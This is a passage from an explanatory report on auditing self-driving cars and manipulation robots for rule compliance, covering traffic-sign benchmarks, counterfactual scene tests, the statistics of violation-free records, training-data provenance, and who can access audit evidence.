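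Field tests can use scenarios designed to provoke violations. Jian and colleagues installed a monitor that checks for traffic-law violations in the cars of 20 teams at a Chinese self-driving competition. The cars drove on real roads and reacted to virtual traffic in 15 such scenarios. Seventeen of the 20 systems crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings.

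These figures count systems that broke a rule at least once, so they don't show how often the cars would do so in ordinary traffic. The scenarios were modelled on places where people often break the rules too, but nobody drove the same course by hand for comparison, so the test can't show whether any system learned its violations from people.

### Thirty-four signs and seventeen planners

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) is a closed-loop test of 34 traffic signs, placed on real street layouts from Moscow, with an automatic check for each sign. Its 5,800 test scenes span 29 types of scenario, covering priority, speed, obstacles and choice of route. In each scene, the sign should change what the vehicle does. At a no-entry sign, for example, the forbidden road is the shortest way to the destination.

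A planner passes a scene only if it obeys the sign and reaches the destination, since a car that never moves would otherwise pass as lawful. Of the 17 planners tested, eight were standard ones with no explicit access to the rules, and another eight were the same planners with hand-written sign rules added.

| Planner | How it works | Scenes passed | Passed with sign rules added |
|---|---|---|---|
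| IDM | A hand-written formula for following other cars | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| PPO | Trial and error in simulation | 3.2% | 77.4% |
| CaRL | Trial and error with simple rewards | 2.9% | 80.0% |
| PlanT-2 | Imitation | 5.9% | 67.3% |

Four variants of IDM with different settings passed 8.8 to 9.0 per cent, so the hand-written planners did slightly better than the learned ones, but the difference is tiny compared with the effect of adding the rules. IDM is rule-based only in that people wrote its formula, which covers distance and speed but not signs. The low scores therefore mostly show what happens when a planner has no information about the law, and are weak evidence that any of these planners has a preference for breaking it.

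The seventeenth planner shows that imitation can teach the rules. Smirnova and colleagues gave PlanT-2 the signs as an input and trained it on about 29,000 successful, lawful runs by the planners with added rules. It then passed 72.3 per cent of scenes and broke the sign's rule in only 3.4 per cent of runs. In most of its other failures, it obeyed the sign but didn't reach the destination. It had the most trouble with roundabouts and pedestrian crossings, where it followed the rule about 81 per cent of the time.

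General driving scores would not have revealed these differences. Among the nine planners without built-in sign rules, the usual driving score was almost unrelated to the share of scenes passed, and planners that drove faster tended to pass fewer scenes. Five of the nine are versions of IDM, so the exact correlations mean little.

The benchmark labels each sign for the planners, so it can't detect a car that misreads signs, and it tests only one rule at a time. It also includes no human drivers, so to compare a policy with its demonstrators, an auditor would have to run the same checks on recordings of people who encountered the same signs.

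### Changing one thing at a time

A policy that slows down at stop signs may be responding to the sign, the painted line or the shape of the junction. Smirnova and colleagues tested this by replaying 580 scenes with the retrained PlanT-2, leaving the signs in place as unlabelled objects to hide their meaning. Compliance fell from 90.3 to 28.9 per cent, so the policy had mostly been following the signs.

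At pedestrian crossings, compliance stayed at 100 per cent in these scenes without the sign, but the road markings and the people were still visible. This result is more reassuring if the policy is responding to the people than if it is relying on the markings. Another test with the markings removed would show which it is.

The same method can measure a trade-off between time and rules:

| Change | What a change in conduct would suggest |
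|---|---|
| Surrounding traffic drives at 60 km/h instead of 50 | The policy takes its speed partly from other cars |
| The posted limit drops from 50 to 30 km/h | The policy reads the limit and gives it some weight |
| A pedestrian waits at the junction | The policy stops more fully when the risk is higher |
| The lawful route becomes two minutes longer | The policy obeys the sign only while obeying is cheap |

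If a car speeds up when the surrounding traffic does but ignores a lowered speed limit, it is following other drivers. If it ignores both changes, it may have learned a usual speed for that kind of road. Auditors have to run each version of the scene many times, because a policy that samples its actions can behave differently in identical scenes.

These tests need a simulator or a closed track, and changing a scene can make it unlike anything in the training data. Removing every sign from a main road may disrupt a policy's behavior for reasons unrelated to its norms. The tests also don't show where a habit came from, because cars programmed to match traffic would produce the same result as cars that learned to do it.

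### When the test finds no violations

Suppose a car meets 300 stop signs and stops at every one. If its true violation rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this clean record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The test therefore rules out rates above roughly 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. A fleet that passes a million stop signs a day would run 10,000 of them at a 1 per cent rate.

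More generally, the highest rate *p* that is still plausible after *n* clean encounters satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean encounters, and 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000. Had the Belgian testers seen no speeding in their 29 segments, the true rate could still have been almost 10 per cent.

The formula assumes that the encounters are independent. If a car passes each of 30 signs ten times and always does the same thing at the same sign, the 300 encounters provide only 30 independent observations. The plausible rate across all signs then rises to 9.5 per cent. Tesla's European tests repeated fixed routes, so their thousands of encounters with stop signs provide fewer independent observations than the total suggests.

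A software update also weakens the evidence. The new version is a different policy, and clean encounters with the old one are evidence about the new one only insofar as the two behave alike. A company that updates its cars every few weeks needs a fixed set of tests to run on every version.

### Tracing a fault to its data

When an audit finds a fault, the developer needs to know which recordings trained that version of the policy. *RoboLineage*, released in June 2026, tracks this history, called provenance, for manipulation robots. It logs accepted recordings, freezes them as a dataset before training begins, and links the finished policy to that dataset, to the version of the training code and to the policy it was developed from.

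Suppose version 7 of a policy wrenches drawers open and version 6 didn't. The team can list the recordings that are only in the newer dataset and look for forceful ones. If the forceful ones all come from one week, the team can check whether a new operator had started or someone had changed the robot's settings. It can then retrain without those recordings and measure the force again. Influence functions could rank the listed recordings by their estimated effect on the behavior, but the team would still need the list first.

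If the two datasets are identical, the cause is probably the training code or the robot. Ruling out the data can be as useful as finding a bad demonstration.

The record added only 68 kilobytes to each recording, less than a thousandth of the size of the raw data. Software did most of the reviewing, which cut the staff time for a batch of 30 recordings from 130 to 54 minutes. In a test on 500 recordings, the software's decisions matched the experts' 96.4 per cent of the time, and it accepted about 4 of the 194 recordings that the experts had rejected.

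The reviewers judge each recording against a written description of the task and what counts as success. If the description doesn't mention checking a glass for cracks, the record will show that a careless demonstration was accepted but not that it was careless. The tests also did not measure how much the provenance record helps, and nobody has tried the system on a large fleet across many sites.

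### Conduct tests for manipulation robots

Most tests of manipulation policies measure whether the robot finishes the task. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), is one of the few that deal with conduct. A model receives an instruction and a description or picture of a scene, and judges whether following the instruction would be desirable. Some versions also give the model a written list of principles, called a constitution, to see whether its answers improve.

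*Gemini Robotics* (2025) scores a model by the share of its answers that agree with human judgements of what is safe. Some questions are based on real injury reports. DeepMind trained its Gemini Robotics-ER models on similar questions, so a high score may partly reflect practice. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduces a second version of the test, with more injury scenarios, generated videos and questions about physical limits.

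ASIMOV tests what a model knows about safety, which matters because a robot that can't recognise a hazard won't reliably avoid it. But a robot may still act unsafely when its model gives the right answers. For example, the model may say correctly that a cracked glass should be thrown away, while the part of the system that controls the arm puts glasses away without inspecting them because its demonstrators did. The question-and-answer tests also don't measure how hard a robot pulls, how close it passes to people or which checks it skips when a task is running late.

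The procedure for cars could fill this gap. The rule for a glass has the same form as the rule for a stop sign:

G(putting glass away ⇒ O(glass inspected))

A rule for moving near people could be G(person within 0.5 m ⇒ arm slower than 0.25 m/s), where G means "always" and the task's owner chooses the thresholds. This rule is easier to verify than the one that requires a check when putting away glasses, because sensors can measure distance and speed. For the glasses rule, an auditor could compare how often the operators and the policy skip the check, and whether either skips it more often when there are more glasses to put away.

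### Who can see the evidence

| Evidence | Company | US regulator | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | All of it | Not in the Tesla request | Public datasets only |
| What the car detected and planned | All that it logs | For incidents, on request | Rarely |
| The policy, for use in simulation | Yes | Test results, on request | Research policies only |
| Conduct on public roads | Its whole fleet | Complaints and crash reports | Whatever they can film or drive |

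Only the company can carry out all four steps of the audit. It also has an interest in the result, and its staff choose the thresholds.

NHTSA can demand extensive information from a company. In PE25012, its investigation of traffic violations by Teslas, it asked for the software and map version in each car at the time of each incident, and for miles driven with the system on and off. It also requested every relevant test and simulation, including drafts, and an account of how consistently the system obeys the law. A company that doesn't answer fully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

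These powers are better suited to investigating known incidents than to finding habits that nobody reports, such as rolling stops at empty junctions. Tesla can also ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, which limits what outsiders learn from its answers.

Police notices are another source of evidence in California. Since July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice goes to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Previously, police had nobody to ticket, as in San Bruno in 2025, when they stopped an empty Waymo. The notices will give a poor estimate of how often cars break traffic laws, because an officer has to see the violation.

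California's law on disclosing training data probably doesn't help auditors. Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train generative AI, which it defines as systems that produce content such as text, images and video. A policy that produces steering commands seems to fall outside that definition. Even if the law covered it, a summary of the datasets wouldn't show how many of the recorded drivers stopped at stop signs.

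Outsiders can do more than the table may suggest. The Belgian speed test, for example, needed only one car. A drone above a junction on a robotaxi route could record human drivers and robotaxis at the same stop line. Using the same camera and the same definition of a stop for both would give outsiders a well-matched comparison without the company's help, though they would still have to guess what each car had detected.

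A company could also let outsiders audit its data while keeping nearly all of its video private. The auditor would submit a rule in temporal logic, and the company would run it on both the training data and the fleet's driving, then return the counts for each type of junction. To check that the company had reported the counts honestly, the auditor would need to inspect a random sample of clips, chosen after the company had committed to its figures. The audit would show whether the cars roll through stop signs as often as the people they learned from.
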